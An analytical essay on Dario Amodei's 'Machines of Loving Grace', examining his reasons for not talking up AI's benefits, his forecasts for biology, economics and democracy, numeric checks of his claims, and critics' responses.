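# Dario Amodei's case against grandiose AI optimism in "Machines of Loving Grace"

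## What reasons did Amodei give for not talking up AI's benefits?

*Machines of Loving Grace* is an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on how AI could improve human life. He published it on his website in October 2024. Most of it consists of predictions about medicine, mental health, poverty, democracy and work in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means, roughly, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. In the preface, Amodei gives four reasons why he and Anthropic had until then said little about such benefits, and then explains why he wrote the essay anyway.

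Amodei trained as a biophysicist, worked on AI at Google, and became vice president of research at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. He left in 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year with his sister Daniela and several former colleagues. Anthropic builds and sells Claude, a family of AI models that write, answer questions and produce software. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that commits to a public purpose alongside profit. The founders set out that purpose in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where they wrote that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and that they were not confident it would go well.

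Because Amodei talks so much about danger, many people take him for a pessimist. Fortune (2025) contrasted his "much gloomier outlook" with the optimism of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang. Amodei rejects the label in the essay's first paragraph. He thinks most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad its risks could be, and he focuses on the risks because he sees them as the only obstacle to a good future.

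Other people in the industry had already praised that future in a very different tone. In October 2023, the venture capitalist and Netscape co-founder Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he announced that he was there "to bring the good news" (Andreessen, 2023). Much of the manifesto is a creed, with many sentences beginning "We believe". He holds that more technology can solve any material problem, that humanity could easily grow to 50 billion people and then settle other planets, and that slowing AI costs lives and is therefore "a form of murder". He counts "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the slogans of a long campaign against technology, and he closes with a list of "patron saints". Andreessen denies being a utopian, but a headline by Meyer (2023) called the manifesto "both political and utopian, despite his denials".

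Altman published "The Intelligence Age" on his personal site in September 2024, the month before Amodei's essay. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024) highlighted its boldest prediction, that AI far beyond human ability might arrive within that time. Altman also forecast "massive prosperity" and a time when fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics would seem commonplace (quoted in Fortune, 2024). He allowed for some disruption to jobs but expected most jobs to change slowly. In *An AI Call to Arms*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler called these promises "grandiose (and vague)" and wondered whether Altman had timed them to help OpenAI raise more than $6 billion. Amodei mentions neither Andreessen nor Altman in his preface, but he says he wanted to avoid two things, an inflated tone and a financial motive.

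### Reasons to say less

Amodei calls his first reason "maximize leverage". He thinks the development of AI and many of its benefits are more or less inevitable because powerful market forces drive them. A company that could make a fortune from a cancer drug, for example, doesn't need to be persuaded to look for one. But he thinks what people do now can greatly change how likely the risks are. If effort should go where it changes the outcome most, someone with limited time and limited public attention should devote both to the risks.

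This conclusion holds even if the benefits are large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a great benefit has a 95 per cent chance of arriving, and that a year of advocacy would raise the chance to 95.1 per cent. If the same year spent on a danger as bad as the benefit is good would cut its probability from 10 per cent to 9, working on the danger does ten times as much good. It also protects the benefit, because a bad enough catastrophe would prevent it. Amodei allows for this when he calls the benefits inevitable "unless the risks derail everything".

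Anthropic had reasoned in much the same way in 2023. In *Core views*, it sorted possible futures by how hard it would be to make AI safe, and it planned for the harder cases because nothing it did would matter very much if the problem turned out to be easy. The same document contains a reason for restraint that Amodei leaves out of the preface. Anthropic generally did not publish research that makes AI more capable, because it did not want to speed the technology up, and after training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, it used the model for safety research before offering it to the public. Enthusiasm can plausibly speed AI up too, by drawing in money and rivals, which gives a company worried about the pace of AI another reason not to talk up its benefits.

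The leverage argument depends on the claim of inevitability, which Amodei weakens later in the essay. He is less confident that AI will bring growth to poor countries than that it will invent new technology, and he warns that success there "is not guaranteed and depends on our collective efforts". He calls his best case, in which developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year, "a dream scenario, not what happens by default". He is gloomier still about politics. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace, and he worries that it will give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He writes that liberal democracy's triumph is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and that people who want AI to favour it will "have to fight for that outcome".

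Read strictly, this is not a contradiction. Amodei wrote "many (not all)" of the benefits, and the ones he treats as coming regardless are mostly inventions. Someone could find a cure that never reaches people in sub-Saharan Africa, where he puts income at about $2,000 a head, compared with $75,000 in the United States. The qualification is therefore best read as a limit on the argument's scope.

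The limit has a cost, however. Where a good outcome depends on what people choose to do, the leverage argument favours talking about that outcome, and it cannot explain why Anthropic had said so little about it. Amodei could reply that a world of AI-backed dictatorships is itself a risk, so that anyone warning about it is already doing what the argument recommends. That seems right for democracy. It is less convincing for poverty, where much of what is at stake is a gain that may simply never arrive. (Amodei would call a failure to share the gains "a terrible moral failure", which suggests that he does not regard it as a secondary matter.)

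Amodei is also not quite consistent about which benefits depend on effort. He says that progress against poverty does, but in the next section he writes that AI will "structurally" advance health and alleviate poverty, and he contrasts both with democracy. In an interview soon after the essay, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he contradicted the essay by dropping the qualification about effort altogether, calling the market a "very healthy organism" that would "produce all the positive things".

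Amodei's argument also has a problem with timing, because a benefit can be inevitable and still come late. When Andreessen talks of murder, he is thinking of people who die while they wait for a cure. Amodei himself complains that clinical trials are slower than they need to be. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks they arguably should have taken about two. If public argument can shorten delays like that, then talking about the benefits has some leverage even though the market will supply them anyway. To keep his conclusion, Amodei needs the extra premise that an hour spent speeding up the benefits does less good than an hour spent reducing the risks. He may well believe this, and it may well be true, but he does not argue for it in the preface.

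His next reason is to "avoid perception of propaganda", which rests on two claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that AI companies that go on about the benefits of AI can sound to audiences like propagandists, or like people trying to distract from the downsides. Listeners have good grounds for this suspicion, because a company that sells AI would praise it whether or not the praise was true, so they learn almost nothing from hearing it. A warning from the same company is more credible because it seems to go against the company's interest, although a cynic can answer that calling a product dangerously powerful is one way to advertise it.

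Amodei also gives a moral reason, which would apply even if no listener were critical. He thinks it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", a finance phrase for publicly praising what you stand to profit from. He does not explain how this does harm, but he described something similar in a 2023 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said that tying yourself to the approval of a crowd can destroy your mind and sometimes your soul. His example was a type of researcher who becomes known on Twitter as a sceptic of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, then privately starts to change his mind but finds that he cannot change his public persona. The same thing could happen to an executive who praises his product every day, though for money rather than approval. On this reading, propaganda first harms the propagandist's own judgement. Amodei objects only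 to doing "too much" of it, however, not to doing it at all.

In that interview Amodei also said that friendly faces can mislead, and that he would rather people thought about the "nameless, bureaucratic institution and its incentives" than about him. Anthropic's financial incentives have since become much larger. The company had nearly a thousand employees when he spoke to the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. On a web page for its share offering, Anthropic puts revenue for the third quarter alone at $17.0 billion. The same page quotes the founders' hope that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach", which is both a forecast and a sales pitch to investors.

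### Reasons to say it differently

Amodei's remaining reasons concern how people talk about AI's benefits more than how much. The first is to "avoid grandiosity". He writes that he is often put off by how "many AI risk public figures (not to mention AI company leaders)" discuss the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. They sound to him as if they had a personal mission to bring that world about, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation".

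In the preface, Amodei aims his criticism of grandiosity first at people who warn about AI, his own side. They can be as grandiose about averting doom as others are about delivering paradise. He includes company leaders only in a parenthesis, though a reader who comes to the preface from Altman's "The Intelligence Age" may take it as a swipe at Altman.

In the preface, Amodei uses "grandiosity" to mean that speakers give themselves too large a role. The word doesn't refer to the size of their predictions, and he happily calls his own radical by most standards. Anthropic had used the word differently in *Core views*, to describe the size of a claim. It conceded there that its expectation of huge effects from AI "may sound implausible or grandiose" and that nearly everyone who had made such a claim about their own work had been wrong.

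Amodei thinks it is dangerous both to view companies as shaping the world unilaterally and to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms. He doesn't argue for either claim in the preface, but he made most of the argument for the first on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said there that the spread of powerful AI requires "popular and democratic legitimacy", and that a small group of developers cannot decide what is best for everyone. He thought it would be wrong for them to try, and that it would not work in practice. He doesn't explain the danger of religious language. Presumably it is that people who believe in salvation find it hard to weigh the downsides or accept that the plan is failing. Andreessen's manifesto, with its good news and its saints, is a clear example of the religious tone, but a poor example of the unilateral mission, because Andreessen gives the leading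 role to markets rather than to any one firm.

The other reason is to "avoid 'sci-fi' baggage". Amodei complains that the small community of people who discuss radical AI futures does so in the style of science fiction, with uploaded minds, space exploration and a general cyberpunk mood. He thinks this puts most people off and leads them to take the claims less seriously. He adds that he is not calling the technologies impossible. Later in the essay he says that uploading a human mind into software is almost certainly possible in principle, though unlikely within the period he is discussing.

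Amodei's more interesting complaint is that the science-fiction style carries unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable. Andreessen's figure of 50 billion people, for example, looks like a forecast but also implies that more people are better and that Earth is too empty. A reader excited by starships may accept that judgement without noticing it. This objection is partly about fairness in argument, and it would hold even if the public loved science fiction.

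Amodei rejects the term AGI on similar grounds. In a footnote he calls it imprecise and says it has gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype", and he proposes "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" instead. He told Fridman that people in 1995 might have said "supercomputers" would one day sequence the genome, but although computers kept getting faster, there was no day when the supercomputer arrived. He expects AI to improve along a similarly smooth curve, and he thinks that talk of AGI as a distinct event encourages people to wait for a threshold that does not exist. In another footnote he tells readers who find his predictions tame to "touch grass", and adds that tameness is good for society, which can absorb only so much change at once.

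A concrete style can do much to address both of these worries. If Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, he isn't presenting himself as a prophet, and readers can ask what the guess is based on and see what it assumes is important. But no style can remove his financial interest. He gains from demand for Claude whether he writes about space colonies or malaria vaccines, and a sober, well-informed account of AI's benefits may well increase that demand more than an extravagant one.

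Amodei also offers no evidence for his claims about audiences, which a survey could check. People may discount AI companies' praise of AI less than he supposes, or they may like the science-fiction imagery. His moral claims do not depend on the answer. If the public loved company leaders who talked like prophets, the danger of companies shaping the world alone would be greater.

### Why he wrote the essay anyway

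After giving his reasons for reticence, Amodei says that it is still "critical to have a genuinely inspiring vision of the future". He argues that much of what powerful AI brings will be dangerous or adversarial, and that people who disagree about a great deal will have to cooperate to get through it. In his view, fear can motivate them to some extent, but to keep going they also need something to fight for. It has to be an outcome that leaves everyone better off, because otherwise they will not set aside their quarrels.

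On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei said the leverage argument might be perfectly logical, but "If you only talk about risks, your brain only thinks about risks." He took the dangers as seriously as before and had changed only how he talked about them. He had also noticed that investors and AI companies constantly praised the benefits but rarely got specific, and he thought it would be valuable for someone from "the risk side" to describe them in detail. In July 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that he and Anthropic had often described the benefits better than self-described optimists had. He said he felt obliged to warn about the risks because the world could be so good if people got everything right.

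So the case for hope is better seen as a correction to the leverage argument than as a rival to it. If people work harder on the dangers once they can picture what lies beyond them, then describing the benefits helps reduce the risks, which makes it a good use of time by the leverage argument's own standard. Amodei offers only his own impression as evidence that people respond this way. The case for hope also gives him no reason to talk about benefits most of the time, and he says in the preface that he and Anthropic will probably keep talking a lot about risks.

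The argument matters most for the benefits that Amodei does not think are inevitable. Drug companies will look for cures whether or not anyone feels inspired. But by his own account, growth in poor countries and the survival of democracy depend on the voluntary efforts of a great many people, and a hopeful essay has to reach those people.

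## What kind of optimism did he offer instead?

A hopeful vision can rally people only if they find it believable, and Amodei tries to make his believable by being specific. He admits that everything in the essay "could very easily be wrong" and that he may be mistaken about most of the details. He includes them because he thinks a concrete picture advances a discussion more than an abstract and heavily hedged one. He defines the technology, lists what would hold it back, and then guesses how much faster each field would progress.

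### Powerful AI and two extremes

Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's large language models, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT. It could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It could also do anything a person working remotely can do with text, sound, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and would ask for clarification when needed during long tasks. It would have no body, but could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would each work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together, which Amodei sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

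He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, or much later, but he set timing aside and described what could happen in the five to ten years after its arrival. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on AI's risks, repeats the definition, so the hopes and fears in the two essays concern the same kind of AI.

Amodei rejects the idea, often called the Singularity, that a country of geniuses would transform the world within days as each improvement led to the next. Intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", he writes, and even geniuses have to build hardware and wait for experiments to finish. He also rejects the opposite view, that missing data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that greater intelligence would add very little. He notes that the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias have raised this as a serious concern, though he doubts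 that they fully believe it. He says he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster, especially if they could act as well as analyse.

That leaves a great deal of room between a few days and never. To narrow it, Amodei borrows an idea from economics.

### What holds intelligence back

An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. Economists would say that the marginal returns to pilots are low. Amodei proposes to ask the same thing about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? Where the answer is "not much", something else must be scarce. He lists five such limiting factors:

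- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and a cancer cure may need many experiments in sequence, each building on the last.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow so quickly that far more computing power buys only a slightly longer forecast.
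- Constraints from humans. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both work, but he thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced their impact.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer needs a minimum amount of energy for every bit it erases.

Most of these limits can loosen with time, and only the physical laws are absolute. AI might develop test-tube experiments that replace animal ones, speed up the building of a bigger accelerator, or help make clinical trials cheaper. Amodei therefore expects other factors to hold AI back heavily at first, and AI to find more and more ways around them later. He also thinks AI will probably help to build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine, because extra intelligence adds less and less when other things are scarce.

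Readers can use the framework to decide what to ask about each field, but it has no numbers for how fast progress will be. Someone who expects AI to replace most animal experiments within two years can accept the list, and so can someone who expects it to take thirty.

### How he gets a century of biology into a decade

Amodei makes his most detailed case about biology. He knows that many biologists doubt AI can do much for them, commonly because they think it can analyse their data better but cannot produce more data or improve its quality. He replies that they are picturing a tool for data analysis, while he means a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods.

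He then estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring living things or for intervening in them precisely. His examples include CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, and mRNA vaccines. He thinks these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. At ten times the speed, 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

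The tenfold figure depends on a shortage of intelligence being the main limit on discovery. As evidence, Amodei notes that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria use CRISPR in their immune systems, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects were often cheap afterthoughts, which suggests that money was not the main constraint. Many discoveries also do not depend on one another, so AI biologists could pursue many at once.

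Some of this evidence has other explanations. Scientists who succeed once tend to get better laboratories and more grants, which help them succeed again. Amodei says that a lack of support from other scientists often delays promising work for years, citing the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. This belongs under constraints from humans on his own list. A more intelligent scientist might have had the idea sooner but still waited as long for funding.

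The step from faster discoveries to faster progress overall is also shaky. If the major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace, biology as a whole moves only 5.5 times as fast, and 50 to 100 years of progress takes about 9 to 18 years. Amodei avoids this result by asserting that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries. He may be right, but much of his case for a compressed century depends on that assertion.

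His reason for doubting a much faster pace is more convincing. Amodei says he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The average speed is the same if the 1,000 years take ten, but experiments take time, and some have to follow others. Suppose a treatment needs four rounds of experiments and each takes six months. It will take two years however clever the researchers are, so after one year they will have no treatment. But if AI runs thousands of these projects side by side, they can all finish within the decade.

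Amodei thinks clinical trials will slow progress less than people expect. In his view, trials take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to measure a small benefit. The average cancer drug, he says, extends life by a few months. A drug with a large effect is easier to test and approve. He allows about a year from start to finish for such a drug, which is enough time for a few attempts within his ten-year timeframe.

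### Where his confidence runs out

Amodei applies the same reasoning to neuroscience and guesses that AI could help cure most mental illness. He is less confident after that, in large part because of the limiting factors. Economies involve more human constraints than laboratories do, and corruption and weak institutions also get in the way. He doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy, and he thinks governments should not hand theirs over even if it could. He is hopeful mainly because several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century after their planners got a few important decisions right. He thinks AI advisers might match or beat that growth.

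Politics is also difficult in a way that curing disease is not, because people work against one another and a dictator may have AI advisers too. Intelligence can be extremely useful to both sides of a conflict without changing the balance between them, a problem that none of the five factors quite captures. Amodei suggests that AI could help courts be more impartial and help citizens claim every public service the law entitles them to. He calls these ideas "somewhat vague" and admits that they may be "unrealistically utopian".

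He says his section on work is short because he lacks clear answers. He expects people to do well for a while from the parts of their jobs that AI cannot do. If AI handles 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent becomes more valuable and expands to keep nearly everyone employed. In the long run, he thinks AI will become too capable and too cheap for this to continue. A universal basic income might then be a small part of the answer, and he suspects no one has yet imagined the rest well.

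Amodei leaves out mind uploading because he doubts that it will come within the ten years his forecast covers. A time limit is a reasonable way to decide what to include, but he does not discuss the technical and social obstacles that he thinks put uploading beyond it. He does include a doubling of the human lifespan to 150, which many readers will find just as strange. He argues that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so another century of progress, compressed into a decade, might double it again. But another gain of 35 years would only raise it to 110. Amodei concedes that slowing ageing is a different problem from preventing early deaths. He also says in a footnote that, even if researchers did double the lifespan within ten years, they might not know it by then.

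### Two numbers that readers can check

Amodei's dream scenario for the developing world is 20 per cent annual growth, half from better economic decisions and half from the natural spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for China* series shows $13,293 for 2024, when he wrote, and $13,862 for 2025. His claim is therefore nearly right for ten years but badly wrong for five, because reaching China's 2024 level in five years would require growth of about 46 per cent a year.

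His starting figure is also generous. Income per head in sub-Saharan Africa was $1,533 in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita* series for the region. At 20 per cent growth a year, it would take almost 12 years to reach China's 2024 level. The region's population grew by 2.4 per cent in 2024 and its economy by 3.4 per cent, according to the World Bank's *Sub-Saharan Africa (excluding high income)* page. If Amodei's 20 per cent refers to whole economies, as growth figures usually do, population growth would reduce the rise in income per head to about 17 per cent a year, and reaching China's level would take between 13 and 14 years. These comparisons are rough because exchange rates can change dollar figures considerably.

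Amodei adds that the same growth would lift much of the rest of the developing world above the current American level of $75,000. To reach that level in ten years, a country would have to start at about $12,100, not far below China's level, which rules out most poor countries. He offers the whole scenario only as a goal, but he overstates how much people would gain if it were met. That error would matter most to someone who planned around the five-year figure.

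His numbers on cancer hold up better, though he moves between two different claims. He says that death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades, and that this puts humanity on track to eliminate most cancer this century without AI. At that rate, deaths would fall by about 64 per cent over 50 years and 87 per cent over 100, so he is right about deaths if "most" means more than half. But deaths can fall because more patients survive, so the trend cannot show that cancer itself is disappearing. He then says that reductions of 95 per cent or more, in both deaths and new cases, "seem possible". At 2 per cent a year, a 95 per cent fall in deaths would take about 148 years, longer than the 100 years of progress in a compressed century. Amodei does not say that the trend alone would get there, and he mentions new drugs that might stop cancers early, but a reader who takes the 95 per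 cent as an extrapolation will be more optimistic than the trend supports.

Altman's forecast of "massive prosperity" was too vague for anyone to find these problems in it. Being concrete made Amodei's claims easier to check, but not more accurate. The tenfold speed-up is a guess, and putting a number on it can make it look better founded than it is. Some of his claims are still hard to check, because the ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives, and people can disagree about whether an AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in "most relevant fields".

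### What the limits looked like in 2026

Amodei's claims about limiting factors can be tested sooner. If he is right, AI should advance fastest in fields where it needs no laboratory, new data or permission, most obviously mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians announced the day after Alpöge's announcement that several checking programs had accepted the proof.

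According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided much of the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But they didn't have to wait for cells to grow, as biologists often do, and the check took about a day.

Medicine moves at a different speed. Insilico Medicine (2026) used AI to find the biological target for rentosertib, its drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to help design the molecule. In an earlier trial, patients on the highest reported dose, 60 milligrams a day, could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. In September 2026, the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take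 three to four years if things go well.

That is much longer than the year Amodei allows for a drug from start to finish, but it does not refute him, because he was describing drugs with very large effects, made by an AI that can do everything a biologist does. The case shows that a faster start helps little when the last stage takes years. We can't tell from this case whether the delay comes mainly from regulation, the pace of the disease or the size of the drug's effect, and AI could do more about some of these than others.

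Surveys suggest that the same thing is happening across science. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, asked 637 researchers in the United States and Britain how AI had affected their work. The researchers said it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, described the same gap between desk work and lab work.

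The backlog can grow even when laboratories test more ideas than before, if AI supplies new ones even faster. How scientists use AI also matters. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages. Of those who answered a survey, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But most of what these scientists asked for was help with desk work, which is much less than Amodei expects of his virtual biologist.

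Google and OpenAI, the companies behind these studies, sell AI to scientists, so they have an interest in reporting that it saves time. They have less reason to exaggerate the bottlenecks, so their findings about those are more credible. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) said the biggest question for policymakers and science funders was how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

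All of this fits the early stage Amodei described, in which intelligence is plentiful and everything else is scarce, but it gives little support yet to his claim about the later stage. If he is right about that too, AI will begin to shorten the queue it has helped create, by making experiments faster or replacing some of them.

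## Did the essay break its own rules? How critics and supporters responded

Amodei listed the ways in which talk about AI's benefits goes wrong, and within days reviewers were judging his own essay against that list. Some of their criticisms are more convincing than others, partly because critics did not always interpret his rules as he did.

### Grandiosity

Sherwood News' *Another AI manifesto just dropped* charged that Amodei had warned his peers against sounding grandiose and then did "that exact thing" throughout. Its main evidence is two quotations in which he says the changes will surprise nearly everyone and guesses how soon AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries. Amodei had objected to a saviour's tone, and he never promised to avoid large predictions like these. Sherwood News also accused him of treating processing power as "the missing ingredient in all of human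 history", which is hard to reconcile with his five limiting factors.

The essay's last page is better evidence that it broke its own rules. After some 14,000 fairly dry words, Amodei imagines people watching disease and poverty retreat and suspects that "many will be literally moved to tears". He calls the prospect "a thing of transcendent beauty" and ends by saying that "we" can play "some small role in making it real". The investor Albert Wenger, in *machina deus* on Continuations, read this as a longing for gods, in which the "small role" left to people is to create AI gods. He asked Claude whom it most associated with the words "loving grace", and it answered Jesus Christ.

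Amodei warned against the idea of companies shaping the world alone and against treating technological goals in religious terms. His ending follows the first rule but breaks the second. He writes that the good future needs "many brave and dedicated people", and he mentions AI companies only in brackets, as one group that must do its part. But his references to tears and transcendence sound like religious revelation, as does his remark that different attempts to imagine a good world seem to "inevitably lead roughly here". The lapse is short, though, and a reader could cut the last few paragraphs without losing any of the forecasts.

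A few people thought Amodei should have been more grandiose. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #86*, an issue of his newsletter, quoted the pseudonymous commentator Roon, who thought it irresponsible to view the transformation of human nature "in anything short of religious terms". Roon also complained of people who describe the birth of a new species in the language of software sales. Mowshowitz placed himself "mostly in the pro-grandiosity camp". Both disputed Amodei's rule against grandiosity, while most critics disputed only whether he had kept it. But Roon called grandiosity a "faustian tradeoff" that risks "hubristic certainty", which is close to what makes religious talk about technology dangerous.

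### The fundraising

Anthropic was reportedly raising money when the essay came out. Kylie Robison, in The Verge's *Anthropic’s CEO thinks AI will lead to a utopia* (2024), called it "a pitch for investors" and reported that the company hoped for a valuation of $40 billion. She also pointed out that Altman's essay had come shortly before a funding round. Quartz gave a range of $30 to $40 billion for Anthropic's target valuation, while Sherwood News put the existing valuation at about $15 billion and said the company wanted roughly to double it. When daHIFI shared the essay on MetaFilter in *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), one reply paraphrased it as "we're burning cash, for the love of god invest more in us!"

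The timing is weak evidence about motive, because Anthropic needs so much capital that it would struggle to find a date far from a funding round, whether the essay was sincere or cynical. There is also some evidence that the ideas were old. Catherine Olsson, quoted by Mowshowitz, recalled asking colleagues in 2016 what would happen if they succeeded in building AGI. Some had no idea, but Amodei handed her several long documents he had already written. That suggests he believed what he published, though it doesn't explain why he published it in October 2024.

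The writer Richard D. North (2025) noticed that Amodei is confident about biology, where there is money to be made soon, and much more modest about politics, where there is little. He was tempted to conclude that the essay was meant to move Anthropic from the virtuous fringe of the industry to its commercial centre. But the limiting factors explain the same pattern without a commercial motive. North also offered a kinder reading, in which most of the essay is a straightforward account of AI's merits in research and the rest is wishful liberalism.

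Critics paid less attention to a proposal of Amodei's that plainly coincides with his company's interests. In his section on peace, he proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei says this will require close cooperation between governments and private AI companies. He may be right, but the policy would also strongly favor American AI companies.

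Robison made one clear mistake when she listed uploading "your mind to the cloud" among the wonders Amodei envisions, although he had deliberately left it out of his forecast. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic CEO Channels His Inner Altman to Envision AI’s Promise* (2024) then repeated her error.

Still, Amodei's rule was to avoid the *perception* of propaganda, and by that standard he failed, whatever his motives and even though the essay was specific. The Verge even quoted his sentence about propagandists back at him. The evidence is only a handful of articles and a comment thread, but it lends some support to his claim that audiences distrust a company that praises its own technology.

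### Ending on a novel

Amodei criticizes "sci-fi baggage" but ends his essay with a science-fiction novel, Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games*. In the novel, a man from the Culture, a rich and tolerant interstellar society, travels to a brutal empire that chooses its rulers through an elaborate game, and beats the emperor at it. Amodei takes the story to mean that fairness, cooperation and autonomy are a winning strategy even under a tyrant's rules. He admits in a footnote that he is breaking his own rule. In an admiring review, *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, Ralph Losey (2024) noted how reluctantly Amodei admitted to being a fan.

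Amodei's use of the Culture is a minor offence against tone, but it also conflicts with his better objection to science fiction, which was that it smuggles in assumptions about what sort of future is desirable. The Culture brings a very large one, since vastly superior AIs called Minds govern it while its humans mostly amuse themselves. Mowshowitz argued that Amodei had also misread the plot. The hero wins because he has done nothing but play games all his life, and he goes only because a Mind tricks and coerces him. On that reading, the novel is about an AI using a human to overturn a foreign society.

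Amodei would keep people in charge of courts and economic policy. But one possible economic system he describes for the distant future has AIs giving resources to people based on what the AIs think it makes sense to reward, a judgement that ultimately comes from human values. He says this and the other possibilities he lists all have "tons of possible problems". He doesn't say how much of the society in the Culture novels he wants.

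Others complained that Amodei had gone too far in avoiding science fiction. Paul Crowley, also quoted by Mowshowitz, found it strange to imagine a million Nobel-level minds thinking at a hundred times human speed and then ask what happens if nothing out of science fiction follows. Mowshowitz worried that a rule against "baggage" would in practice forbid people to mention anything a novelist had thought of first. Amodei had said that he was not judging which technologies were possible, but a writer who fears sounding like a novelist may still leave out things he expects to happen.

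### Whose good future?

Benjamin Riley (2024), in *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics*, attacked the values behind the essay. He read the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" as a capitalist's view of thinking, and he mocked Amodei for covering the obstacles quickly and then devoting about 10,000 words to the benefits. The phrase "constraints from humans" annoyed him most. He quoted Amodei's complaint that many social structures are inefficient or harmful but hard to change, and took it as contempt for the people in the way.

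The quotation leaves out the start of the passage, where Amodei says that many things cannot be done without breaking laws, harming people or damaging society, and that an aligned AI would not want to do them. So he thinks AI ought to respect some human constraints, but he sees others as obstacles and would like them removed. He does not say who decides which are which, and this is a better reason for unease than the one Riley gave.

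The word "eugenics" is harder to justify. Historically, eugenicists wanted to improve a population by controlling who had children. Amodei comes closest to the subject when he predicts that genetic prevention of mental illness will be possible and looks forward to people having more control over their own biology. He presents this as individual freedom, and he uses "intelligence" to describe what AI can contribute to a task, not to rank people. Critics of genetic selection argue that many free choices can add up to a social judgement about which lives are worth having. Amodei would need to answer that objection, but what he proposes is very different from such a judgement.

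Critics had stronger objections to the essay's politics. Amodei hopes AI could help citizens find common ground and "drive consensus". North replied that liberal democracy lets conflicting aspirations coexist without violence and does not need consensus. T. Greer, whose objections Mowshowitz summarised, pointed out that liberal parties lose free elections in much of the world. Amodei assumes that free information favours democracy, but Greer's point is that well-informed voters may want something else.

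The entente strategy drew the most criticism. Haydn Belfield, in the same collection of responses, observed that rival states could respond with threats, cyber-attacks or blockades instead of giving in. Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news outlet, found the idea of a stronger and scarier West thought-provoking and "almost convincing", but also thought Amodei spent much of the essay hedging.

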